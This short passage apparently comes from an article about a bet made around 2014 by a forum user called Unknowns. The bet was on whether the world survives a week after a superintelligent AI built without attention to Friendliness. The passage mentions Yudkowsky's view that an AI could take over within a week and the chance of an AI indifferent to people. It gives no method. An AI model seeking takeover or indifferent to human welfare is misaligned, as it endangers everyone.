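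The terms of the bet were loose. Unknowns thought a week would be long enough to see whether the world survived, because Yudkowsky seemed to think an AI could take over in that time. The AI would count as superintelligent if it was clearly more intelligent than any human. One reader wondered how Unknowns would prove that the designers hadn't paid attention to Friendliness. Any developer who has done some safety work can say they paid attention to it, so the bet may never be decided.

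Unknowns predicted victory in the post from about 2014, which readers voted down to a score of −3. Even a clear win wouldn't prove that machines come to share human values, because the world could also survive an AI that didn't care about people but couldn't destroy them.
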